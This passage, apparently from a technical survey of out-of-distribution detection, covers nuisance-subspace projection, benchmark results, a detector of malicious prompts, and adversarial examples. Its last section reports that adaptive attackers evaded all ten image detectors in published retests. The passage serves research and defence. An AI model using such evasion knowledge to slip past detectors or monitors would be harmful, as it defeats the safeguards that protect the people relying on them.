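| Unrelated cells | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
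| Chest X-rays of children instead of adults | 92.7% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Different kind of skin lesion | 50.9% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Average | 81.6% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

Weighting raised the autoencoder's average by 4.4 points, but about three quarters of that gain only made up for how far the autoencoder trailed PCA when both were scored by plain length. The comparison does not include a weighted PCA residual, which would better isolate the benefit of weighting.

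Di Salvo and colleagues tested familiar tissue under new conditions, but treated it as input that the detector should flag. MaRS flagged images from a new scanner more reliably than images of a new type of tumour. A hospital that had just replaced its scanner and wanted warnings only about unfamiliar disease would get many false alarms.

Their choice follows the benchmark that supplied the tissue images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that researchers should measure how well a detector recognises images taken under changed conditions instead of merging them with the normal ones. Medical training data are often scarce or private, so developers may be unable to make a classifier work on every scanner, and a warning is then safer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats changed conditions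 as something to detect, because they can make a network's answers unreliable.

### Random changes to the remainder

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a score called P-OCS. It uses PCA to split a feature vector z into a part P z inside the main normal directions and a part outside them. It leaves P z alone, multiplies the outside part by a random matrix A, and measures how far the vector moves:

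z' = P z + U A Uᵀ z, score = ‖z' − z‖

The columns of U are the directions outside the main ones. The matrix A combines a random rotation with a random stretching of each direction. The procedure can repeat this step and add up the movements, but one step was enough in the experiments.

P z cancels out, so the score for one step is ‖(A − I) Uᵀ z‖, the length of the remainder after a random reweighting. Unlike the weights in MaRS, the random weights do not reflect how much normal inputs vary, so it is unclear why they should help.

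On a collection of skin images, P-OCS reached an AUROC of 100%, compared with 99.77% without the random step. Huang and colleagues report that adding the step also cut the false positive rate at 95% detection from 42% to zero. But a rate of 42% would limit the AUROC to about 98%, so the 42% and 99.77% figures cannot both be right. The perfect score also suggests that the test was too easy to be useful for comparing scoring rules.

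In the tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the abnormal inputs were images of scenes, plants and animals, and textures. None of the experiments included familiar objects under changed conditions, so they don't show whether new lighting or a new camera would cause false alarms.

### Subtracting a background model

Another way to discount irrelevant variation is to score each input with two models and take the difference. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with generative models, which assign a probability to a whole input. One model, p, learns from normal inputs. The background model, p₀, learns from copies with random changes that destroy most of the meaningful content but preserve general statistics. The score is

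log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value indicates an anomaly. Suppose an input consists of a background b and a content s that are independent under both models. The score is then

[log p(b) − log p₀(b)] + [log p(s) − log p₀(s)]

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the content counts.

For example, both models might give the background of a normal picture a log-probability of −500, while its content gets −20 under p and −30 under p₀. An abnormal picture with a plainer background might get −300 under both models for the background, and −60 under p and −40 under p₀ for the content. The total under p is then −520 for the normal picture and −360 for the abnormal one, so p alone rates the abnormal picture as more probable. Subtracting the total under p₀, which gives the log of the likelihood ratio, cancels the background and leaves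 10 for the normal picture and −20 for the abnormal one, so the normal picture scores higher. Ndiour and colleagues note that the ratio outperformed the plain likelihood.

The effect of a new lamp cancels out only if it lowers both models' log-probabilities by the same amount. This isn't guaranteed, because neither model was trained on pictures taken under that lamp.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and other colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to feature vectors:

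R(x) = min over classes c of [D²(x; μ_c, Σ) − D²(x; μ₀, Σ₀)]

Here μ_c is the mean of class c and Σ is the covariance within classes. The background distance uses the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of all the training data, ignoring the classes. For Gaussian distributions, the squared Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the log-probability plus a constant, so this score is also a likelihood ratio.

Suppose two equally large classes have means of −3 and 3 along the first of two axes, and each class has a variance of 1 along both axes. The total variance is then 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

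| Input | Features | Distance to nearest class | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Familiar object, new lamp | (3, 5) | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| New object between the classes | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The lamp moves the object only along the second axis, where the classes do not differ, so the two distances grow by the same amount and the change cancels out. The same is true of any movement uncorrelated with the differences between classes. The relative distance effectively removes all those directions without any examples of changed lighting.

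It also removes the evidence of some anomalies. A new object at (3, 5), for example, would score −0.9 too. A factory that inspects a single product has only one class, so Σ and Σ₀ are identical and every input scores zero.

### Combining the remainder with class scores

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, by multiplying the feature vector by a matrix of weights. Changing the feature vector in some directions has no effect on any logit, but *ViM* (2022) points out that these directions can still reveal unfamiliar inputs. On pictures of textures, the angle between the feature vector and the directions the classifier uses gave an AUROC of 95.5% on its own. *CORE* (2026) describes how every score that uses only the logits misses this information.

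Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, therefore adds one more logit for "none of the known classes". It equals the length of the remainder outside the main normal directions, multiplied by a constant α that brings it to the same scale as the real logits. As an anomaly score, this amounts to

α ‖r‖ − log Σ exp(logit_k)

The second term is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the others. Suppose the classifier is equally confident about two pictures, with logits of 6 and 1 for each, so the second term is about 6.0 for both. If α is 2 and the remainders have lengths 1 and 4, the scores are −4 and 2, and they differ only because of the remainders.

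Adding class scores can also make detection worse. In the medical comparison by Di Salvo and colleagues, ViM averaged an AUROC of 57.4%, compared with 85.0% for the PCA residual alone. The classifier was a single layer trained on top of a general-purpose network, so its logits may have carried little useful information.

### Counting shifted inputs as normal

A full-spectrum benchmark counts normal inputs as normal even when they appear under changed conditions. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang and colleagues found that detectors with near-perfect results on a classic test did much worse once it included such inputs. They also designed a score to recognise changed conditions, using only simple statistics from a network's early layers, and it got near-perfect results on the classic test. The detectors that did well on that test may therefore have recognised a different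 style of picture rather than a new kind of object.

The ImageNet version in *OpenOOD v1.5* adds three collections to the normal test pictures. One has 10,000 pictures with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Another contains drawings and other artistic renditions, and the third contains new photographs collected much as the originals were. The abnormal pictures stay the same. With the added pictures, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC when the abnormal classes resembled the known ones. MOS, a detector that groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

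In a different test, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, corrupted both normal and abnormal pictures, as fog would on a road, at the highest level of severity. The table compares their results with those of Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who repeated the full-spectrum test. Both papers test the same scoring methods but use different networks and abnormal pictures, so only the change within each pair of columns is informative. ODIN is a score based on class probabilities that also involves a small change to the input.

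| Score | Standard test | Shifted normals added | Clean pictures | All pictures corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 81.6% | 67.7% | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 83.6% | 68.3% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.7% | 58.6% | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.6% | 68.8% | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| ViM | 84.4% | 69.1% | 87.6% | 30.3% |

Adding shifted normal pictures lowered the average results of most of these scores by 14 or 15 points, and some individual results were worse. On 980 new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's own, ViM fell from 65.5% to 45.9%, which means it scored the enlarged set of normal pictures as slightly more abnormal than the new classes. On textures it still reached 93.1%.

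The relative Mahalanobis distance lost about as much as ViM, even though it cancels any change unrelated to the classes. Real corruption evidently also moves features along the directions that separate classes.

When Lee and colleagues corrupted every picture, the three scores that rely on statistics of the training features fell furthest. ViM's 30.3% means that a corrupted normal picture got a higher abnormality score than a corrupted abnormal one about seven times in ten. Lee and colleagues say the scores fell because statistics from clean pictures no longer describe the corrupted ones. That would explain a fall towards 50%, but not a reversal below it. The reversal occurred only in the ImageNet test. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ViM fell only from 75.6% to 62.9%.

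ODIN lost 15 points when only the normal pictures changed, but two when both normal and abnormal pictures changed. This would make sense if corruption raises its scores for both by similar amounts. Such a detector could work in a factory where a new lamp lights every product, if someone adjusts the threshold.

Detection performance also depends on the type of network. On unshifted pictures, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 66.7% with the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 87.2% with the transformer ViT-B/16. *CORE* found that scores based on features varied more between these two types of network than any other kind of score did.

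### What holds up in 2025 and 2026

ASH, which sets the smaller feature values to zero before computing the logits, had the highest full-spectrum average in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, at 76.3%. Their own method, RAS, sorts a new picture's feature values and replaces each with the average training value of the same rank, a stronger version of the adjustment GNL makes in industrial inspection. RAS fell from 86.6% to 70.3%, so giving every picture the same overall distribution of feature values did not make the detector robust.

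Training on more varied pictures helps a little. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, raised one detector's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% on new classes similar to the known ones. It made no difference on new classes that were easier to tell apart from the known ones.

Detectors based on CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, also lose accuracy when conditions change. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, split ImageNet's classes into known and unknown halves, so that both came from the same source, then compared results with both halves under changed conditions. All nine detectors they tested lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points, and the best fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. The ranking hardly changed, which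 suggests that a developer could choose among them using ordinary pictures if the unknown classes are similar.

The detectors did even worse on more practical data. Noda and colleagues used satellite photographs in which the known and unknown classes were types of building or land use, and the year was the condition that changed. The nine detectors scored between 51.4% and 56.4%, close to chance. Their classifiers also labeled the known classes correctly less than half the time, so the features may have lacked the necessary detail.

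The best results come from a detector that learns from the inputs it receives in use. DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps two points in feature space, one for normal inputs and one for abnormal ones. It processes inputs in batches:

1. In the first batch, it divides the inputs into presumed normal and presumed abnormal ones by their highest class probability, and averages each group to get the two points.
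2. In each later batch, it scores an input by its distance from the normal point as a share of its summed distances from both.
3. It divides the batch again by these scores and moves the two points part of the way towards the new group averages.

DART repeats this at several layers and averages the scores. It also swaps the two points if they appear to have changed places. In the ImageNet test, DART scored 96.1% on clean pictures and 89.1% on corrupted ones. With CLIP as the underlying network, it scored 99.7% and 96.3%, while the competing detector that did best on corrupted pictures scored 97.1% and 84.2%.

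DART finds the direction that reveals anomalies only because the batches contain anomalies, which made up half of each batch in the main tests. Lee and colleagues say that tracking stays reliable with 1% abnormal inputs if the two points start in good positions. But a factory's defect rate may be far below 1%, and the defects may not resemble one another. When Lee and colleagues mixed abnormal images from five different sources, the AUROC fell to 68.1%.

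These benchmarks also count shifted pictures as normal, which is debatable. The network in *OpenOOD v1.5* classified 76.2% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 54.4% after the benchmark added the shifted ones. A detector that flags a corrupted picture of a dog is marked wrong, even if the classifier would have called the dog a cat. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues describe an alternative called failure detection, which counts a shifted picture as normal only if the classifier gets it right. This suits a system meant to prevent wrong answers, but it would not suit defect inspection, where there may be no classifier.

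### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues object to any method that detects unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Distance in feature space measures how unusual the features are, and class probability measures how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then given pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where chance is 50%. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features.

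Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of normal and abnormal images to estimate the best result that any score based on those features could achieve. On difficult datasets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds of image, and they conclude that the remaining error is irreducible. They also argue that the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM do not solve the problem, because both estimate the directions to discount from normal data alone.

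The objection is strongest for networks trained to tell a few classes apart. A network trained more broadly may learn features that its final task doesn't need. *OpenOOD v1.5* found that a classifier built on DINOv2, which is trained on unlabeled images, detected unfamiliar images better than a fully supervised network of the same size in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones. Li and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch between what the scores measure and what the user wants to know.

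Lee and colleagues also found evidence that the features often retain useful information when the scores fail. They computed the direction between the true averages of normal and abnormal pictures, which a real detector could not know. Scores along this direction remained accurate under corruption, even though ViM and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. In that test, the features still separated the pictures, but the failing scores emphasised the wrong directions.

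Part of the difficulty is that "a different distribution" does not specify which differences matter. *OpenOOD v1.5* formally defines a distribution as foreign if nearly all its inputs fall where normal inputs are extremely rare. Read literally, that definition would include severely corrupted photographs of dogs, which the benchmark counts as normal. Photographs of correct trays under several lamps show some of the differences to ignore, but they cannot supply a feature that the network never learned, so projecting out the lighting would not have helped to tell the dogs from the cats.

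## When removal helps detection and when it destroys the signal

Cao and colleagues found that projection improved defect detection, even though the removed directions held 42% of the residual energy of defective patches. Fomin found that projection made a detector of malicious prompts slightly worse. A simple model shows how both results can occur and how large the nuisance must be for removal to help.

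### A model of the trade-off

Suppose the feature vectors of normal inputs have mean zero. Ordinary Gaussian noise gives them a variance of 1 in every direction, and a Gaussian nuisance adds a variance of n in every direction inside the nuisance subspace V. An anomaly shifts the vector by a, which has a part a_V inside V and a part a_P outside it.

A detector that knows a can score an input x by a weighted sum, w · x. The score averages zero on normal inputs and w · a on anomalies. Separability is the distance between these averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Its square is

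(w · a)² / ((1 + n)‖w_V‖² + ‖w_P‖²)

where w_V and w_P are the parts of w inside and outside V. The result depends on the weights:

- An unweighted detector uses w = a, which gives ‖a‖⁴ / ((1 + n)‖a_V‖² + ‖a_P‖²).
- An optimally weighted detector divides the part inside V by its variance, so w = a_V / (1 + n) + a_P. This gives ‖a_V‖² / (1 + n) + ‖a_P‖².
- A projected detector ignores V, so w = a_P. This gives ‖a_P‖².

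In this example with invented numbers, ‖a‖² is 9 and 42% of it lies inside V, so ‖a_V‖² is 3.78 and ‖a_P‖² is 5.22. The table gives the separability, with the corresponding AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | No nuisance (n = 0) | Strong nuisance (n = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 3.00 (98.3%) | 1.37 (83.4%) |
| Optimally weighted | 3.00 (98.3%) | 2.37 (95.3%) |
| Projected | 2.28 (94.7%) | 2.28 (94.7%) |

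Projecting out nuisance variation works much better than leaving the features alone, and almost as well as weighting the features optimally, when that variation is strong. If there is no nuisance variation, projection only discards evidence.

The point at which projection starts to help has a simple formula. Let f be the overlap, the share of ‖a‖² that lies inside V. The squared separability is ‖a‖² / (1 + nf) for the unweighted detector and (1 − f)‖a‖² for the projected one. The projected detector is better when

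n > 1 / (1 − f)

With an overlap of 42%, projection is justified only if the nuisance variance exceeds 1.7 times the ordinary noise. With an overlap of 90%, the threshold is 10 times the noise. A large overlap therefore raises the amount of nuisance needed to justify projection, but doesn't rule it out.

### When the nuisance is larger than expected

In the model, the optimal weights are never worse than projection, but they depend on the nuisance variance n. Suppose developers estimate from their training photographs that n is 9, but it is 99 in the factory. The weighted detector's separability falls from 2.37 to 1.87, while the projected detector's stays at 2.28. In this example, projection becomes better once n is a little more than twice the training estimate.

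In *Spotlight inversion by orthogonal projections*, Calvetti, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) study measurements such as X-ray scans, where tissue outside the region of interest also affects the data. Suppose this unwanted contribution is treated as Gaussian noise with an assumed variance. They prove that as this variance grows without limit, the estimate of the region of interest converges to the one obtained by projecting the unwanted contribution out. Projection is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who knows the directions of the nuisance but not its size.

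Weighting should do better when the training data represent the nuisance well. This fits Karam and Campbell's speaker recognition results, where weakening the nuisance directions worked better than deleting them.

A new lamp that stays in place shifts every picture's feature vector by the same amount instead of adding variance. Suppose the threshold allows 5% false alarms when n is 9, and the lamp then moves every vector 10 units in the direction of a_V. The false alarm rate rises to 91% for the unweighted detector and 21% for the weighted one, but stays at 5% for the projected one.

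### When the detector doesn't know the anomaly

A factory doesn't know a, because it has no examples of future defects. It might instead score an input by the squared length of its feature vector. With m features and a nuisance subspace of rank r, this score has a variance of

2(m − r) + 2r(1 + n)²

on normal inputs, and an anomaly raises its average by ‖a‖². Projection removes the second term of the variance but lowers the increase to ‖a_P‖².

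With 768 features, 32 nuisance directions and an overlap of 42%, projection improves this score only if n exceeds about 5.7. When a is known, the threshold for the unweighted detector was only 1.7. The threshold is higher here because the length also includes noise from hundreds of directions that contain no nuisance, and removing V leaves that noise in place.

### Errors in the estimated directions

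So far the model assumes that V is known exactly. Developers have to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong in several ways.

Optimal weighting can perform poorly when there are too few examples. *Convergence of Structured Quadratic Forms* (Combernoux, Pascal and colleagues, 2015) analyses the same model for radar, where a is the echo of a target and the nuisance is a jamming signal. Optimal weighting requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, so it needs about 2m examples to keep half of the ideal squared separability, while projection needs only about 2r. With 768 features and 32 nuisance directions, weighting needs about 1,536 examples and projection about 64.

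The figure for projection assumes that the target's signal lies outside V. Combernoux and colleagues simulated an antenna with 100 sensors and three jammers, one of them at 20°. With six examples, twice the number of jammers, performance broke down when the target came within about 1.1° of that jammer. Detection therefore requires more examples when the anomaly overlaps more with the nuisance.

They also give a formula for how far an estimated direction tilts away from the true one. If K is the number of examples and c = m/K, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is approximately

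(1 − c/n²) / (1 + c/n)

when both m and K are large. With as many examples as features, c is 1. For n = 9, the squared cosine is 0.89, so projecting out the estimated direction leaves 11% of the nuisance variance, or about 1 unit. For n = 1.5, it is 0.33, and two thirds of the variance stays. The formula reaches zero at n = √c, and below that point the nuisance direction can't be distinguished from noise.

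Directions that weak may not be worth removing. Projection improves the unweighted detector only if n is greater than 1, so with at least as many examples as features, removing a direction too weak to find would not help. With one example for every nine features, however, the limit for finding a direction rises to n = 3, so harmful directions with n between 1 and 3 will be missed. These calculations assume independent examples, but patches from the same photograph are not independent, so a few hundred pictures may contain less information than their number of patches suggests.

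### Unstable directions and the choice of rank

Estimated principal directions are also unstable when two of them have similar variances (eigenvalues). Suppose the nuisance has variances of 4.0 and 3.9 along two directions, and sampling error adds a covariance of 0.1 between them. The leading direction then turns by 32°. If the variances were 10 and 3.9, the same error would turn it by less than 1°.

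The Davis–Kahan theorem puts a limit on this rotation. In the form given by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, it is

sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

Here θⱼ is the angle between the true direction j and its estimate, Σ is the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ is its estimate, and the λs are the true eigenvalues in descending order. The sine of the angle is at most twice the error in the covariance matrix divided by the gap between λⱼ and the nearest other eigenvalue. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) suggests thinking of the error as noise and the gap as signal strength.

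The bound can be loose. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) describes the classical version as efficient only when the gap is large, and derives a new bound that works well when the error is uncorrelated with the true matrix. But Yu and colleagues give examples in which their bound is nearly exact, so one can't ignore the gap.

Rotating the directions inside V doesn't affect projection, because the subspace stays the same. The only eigenvalue gap that matters is the one between the last direction removed and the first one kept. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 4, 3.9 and 1, and the error in the covariance matrix is 0.1. If the developer removes two directions, the gap is 0.1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Removing three makes the gap 2.9, and the bound limits the sines of the angles between the true and estimated subspaces to about 0.12. Developers who fix the rank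 in advance could check whether the cutoff falls between two nearly equal eigenvalues.

A higher rank removes more nuisance variation but also loses more evidence. Calvetti and colleagues suggest removing directions until the total nuisance variance left is smaller than the total noise variance in the remaining dimensions. With ten features and nuisance variances of 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, this means removing two directions, which leaves a nuisance total of 7 and a noise total of 8.

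The rule was designed for reconstructing an image and does not account for the anomaly. In the example, it keeps a direction in which the nuisance variance is four times the noise, but removing that direction would help the unweighted detector if less than three quarters of the anomaly's evidence lay along it.

Removing extra directions does little harm if they are random, since each of 768 random directions holds on average only 0.13% of the evidence. But estimated directions are not random. When Cao and colleagues doubled their subspace from 32 to 64 directions, its share of the residual energy rose from 42.0% to 58.5% for defective patches and from 42.1% to 56.8% for normal ones. In speaker recognition, Aronowitz found that removing more directions eventually made the results worse.

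### Shifts that the estimation data don't contain

Adding more examples won't reveal a kind of change that none of them contains. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) proves that, for a linear model, recovering the varying subspace exactly requires about as many training environments as there are varying directions. If a factory's lighting can vary in five independent ways, photographs taken under two lamps would not be enough to identify all five.

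In the model, nuisance inside V has no effect on the projected detector. But in the corruption tests of Cao and colleagues, a strong change of contrast still lowered the projected detector's AUROC on VisA by 23 points, even though one of the alterations used to estimate V changed contrast by a fixed amount. Either the stronger corruption moved the features in directions outside V, or it weakened the evidence of the defects themselves, and the test does not show which.

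### Ordinary and contrastive principal components

Ordinary principal component analysis of the changes caused by new conditions picks the directions with the most nuisance variation, including those that also contain useful information. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) describes a way to take a second dataset into account. It finds the leading eigenvectors of

C_X − α C_Y

where C_X is the covariance of the target data, C_Y is the covariance of the background data, and α sets how strongly to avoid background variation. At α = 0 this is ordinary principal component analysis. As α grows without limit, only directions with no background variation remain eligible.

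To look for nuisance directions, one could use the changes between altered copies as the target and the variation among normal pictures as the background. One could also divide one variance by the other instead of subtracting. These choices can lead to quite different results, as in this invented example:

| Direction | Nuisance variance | Ordinary variance | Difference (α = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
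| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.7 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 50 |

The ordinary method selects A for removal, the difference selects B and the ratio selects C, although C has hardly any nuisance variation. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of their ratio because they have too few paraphrases to estimate the variance in every direction. With a constant of 1, the ratios for A, B and C would be 1.4, 4.0 and 0.5, so the ratio would select B.

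In the inspection experiments, the two methods that compared nuisance with normal variation did worse than the plain one. This may be because an unweighted score is affected by all the variance along a direction, whatever causes it. In the model, direction A has a total variance of 16, so a method that keeps it because its ordinary variation is large leaves the biggest source of spread in the scores. This would also explain why removing the directions of largest ordinary variation worked almost as well as using altered copies. Repeating the comparison with a score that already divides each direction by its ordinary spread would test this conjecture, since the ratio should do better there.

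### Why projection helped with images and hurt with prompts

In the model, the same projection can improve one detector and harm another. When n is 9, it raises the unweighted detector's separability from 1.37 to 2.28 but lowers the optimally weighted detector's from 2.37 to 2.28. The blade detector resembles the unweighted case because it was trained only on normal pictures and compares features without weighting them by their variance. The prompt detector is a supervised probe whose training examples include attacks and many prompt formats, so it can learn to give less weight to directions where the format varies a lot.

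This may be the main reason the results differ, but no one has tested it directly. Fomin applied the projection to a trained probe, while Cao and colleagues applied it to unsupervised detectors, and the two studies used different kinds of data. Fomin's test with random directions shows that the choice of directions mattered, but not why.

The two studies' overlap figures are not comparable either. Cao and colleagues measured the share of the evidence in V, while Fomin measured the share of the probe's squared weights (9.2%). Optimal weights shrink the part inside V, so in the example with n = 9, V holds 42% of the evidence but only 0.7% of the squared weights. The directions Fomin removed may therefore have held much more than 9.2% of the evidence about attacks, unless the weight there mostly reflects shortcuts.

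There is some direct evidence that the amount of nuisance variation also matters. Projection made no difference on unaltered VisA images, but its benefit grew as Cao and colleagues degraded them, peaking at 5.9 percentage points for contrast changes of medium severity.

They also point out that removing directions of ordinary variation helped much more on the engine blades than on MVTec AD and VisA, where conditions do not change and AUROC rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. This comparison is less convincing because an AUROC already above 98% has little room to rise. Assuming Gaussian scores, separability rose by about 0.28 on the blades, 0.29 on MVTec AD and 0.10 on VisA, so removing these directions evidently also helps on some pictures taken under constant conditions.

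The measurements suggest why projection helped. On normal blades under unchanged conditions, the 32 directions in V held 39.5% of the residual energy, about 15 times as much per direction as the rest. In the model, this corresponds to an n of about 14. The direction that best separates defects from normal patches had an overlap of 60.5%. At that overlap, projection improves a score based on squared length only if n is above roughly 10, so it should help here, and the formula predicts about 30% more separability. Over all four conditions, the AUROC rose from 86.7% to 91.0%, which corresponds to about 20% more separability. The agreement is only rough because the real detector uses cosines and scores a picture by its most unusual patches.

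The correlation between dataset and label is a more likely explanation for the prompt result than weak nuisance variation. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts. The nuisance variation probably wasn't weak, since a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time.

Suppose one dataset contains only attacks and another only benign prompts. Their averages differ by d + a, where d is the difference in format and a is the difference between attacks and benign prompts. If d and a are perpendicular and equally long, the format direction estimated from the averages points halfway between them. Projecting it out removes half of the squared length of a, even though a has no component along d, and leaves half of the squared length of d. If the datasets' shares of attacks differ by 50 percentage points instead of 100, the projection removes 20%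 of the squared length of a and leaves 20% of the squared length of d.

Fomin found the directions with a classifier instead of comparing averages, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a classifier trained to recognise an unwanted attribute may also use features of the main task when the attribute and the task are correlated. This can happen even if the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. In the worst case, removal reduces the main classifier to chance accuracy. In experiments on four datasets, removal methods took away useful features and left some of the unwanted ones.

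Altered copies avoid this error, so the 58% overlap for the blades must have another cause, such as a feature that responds to both shadows and burns. Estimating V better could reduce overlap caused by correlated labels, but not overlap built into the features.

Some methods try to correct for the correlation between the task and the unwanted attribute. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the directions for both together, so that neither estimate includes part of the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind keep more of the useful information but lose the guarantee that a linear classifier can't recover the attribute. It proposes a projection meant to keep that information and restore the guarantee.

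High accuracy before removal is a poor guide to how much evidence will remain afterwards. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that with one task direction and one nuisance direction, the share of task information that survives removal is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two directions' effects on the data. Mansouri tested this on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. For water birds on water, the estimated surviving share was 24.8%. The classifier got 93.2% of these birds right when software swapped in another water background, but only 40.6% when it swapped in a land background.

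Land birds on land had a surviving share of 59.0%, and their accuracy fell by 26.7 points. This fits the expected order, but the comparison covers only two groups, and the order of the estimates reversed when Mansouri first subtracted each group's average.

Hounyo (2026), in *Identification and Information after Nuisance Projection*, describes a similar problem in economics. In one simulation, a standard measure of the strength of the data was above 500 before projection, yet the typical estimate had the wrong sign. Hounyo recommends measuring the information that remains after projection, using the same data as the final analysis.

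An experiment on prompts could separate the possible causes by collecting attacks and benign prompts in every format, estimating the format directions within each label, and applying the projection to both a trained probe and an unsupervised distance score. If the type of score matters, projection should help the distance score and do little for the probe. If the probe's earlier performance loss came from the correlation between format and label, that loss should disappear.

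## Inputs made to deceive the detector

An attacker can choose how much a bad input overlaps with the nuisance subspace V, so the average overlap of past anomalies is a poor guide to the next one. When a part breaks by accident, nobody directs the damage towards or away from V. The overlap is then a property of the product, such as the 42% that Cao and colleagues measured for defects on engine blades.

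Most of the research concerns adversarial examples, usually images altered too slightly for a person to notice, and detectors placed beside the classifier that those images are meant to fool. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static attacker, who doesn't know about the detector, from an adaptive attacker, who takes it into account. Tests with natural anomalies or a static attacker don't show that a detector will withstand an adaptive one.

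### Scoring what is left when the picture is removed

Several early detectors treated a picture's visible content as the nuisance. They removed most of it and looked for traces of tampering in the faint signal that remained.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis to express each picture as a list of coefficients, one per component. They divided each coefficient by its standard deviation across ordinary pictures, as the Mahalanobis distance does, and then discarded the components in which ordinary pictures vary most. For CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 numbers each, they kept only the components from about the 2,500th onwards. They scored each picture by the variance of its remaining coefficients.

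On three image datasets, this score had an AUROC of 100% against an attack that alters the image in one large step, and between 92.4% and 100% against one that alters it gradually. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make altered images with normal scores. They never succeeded on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and they failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) detects adversarial examples using methods from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so subtracting each pixel from its neighbour removes most of the scene. The detector records how often one small difference follows another, and a classifier learns how tampering changes these frequencies. The simplest version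 used 686 such features and the largest 34,671. Against the hardest of four attacks, the best version correctly classified 92.3% of original ImageNet photographs and 93.4% of altered ones.

This detector needs examples of tampering, and Liu and colleagues trained a separate one for each attack. They argued that existing methods of evading detectors could not be applied directly because their detector was not a neural network, and they left evasion as an open problem. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), which also proposed borrowing from steganalysis and image forensics, points out that people who hide messages have long tried to evade the detectors they expect to face.

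A third approach compares the classifier's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) makes the copy by reducing the number of colours or smoothing the picture, then adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are 0.90 and 0.10 for the original and 0.85 and 0.15 for the copy, the sum is 0.1. If they change from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.30, the sum is 1.0, and the detector flags the picture. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported an accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against a strong family of attacks, which were static, meaning they were not adapted to the detector.

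### What happened in the retests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could evade all ten. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

Six of the ten detectors also did much worse than their developers had believed against an attacker who did not try to evade them. One detector caught 99% of the altered pictures from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of the originals.

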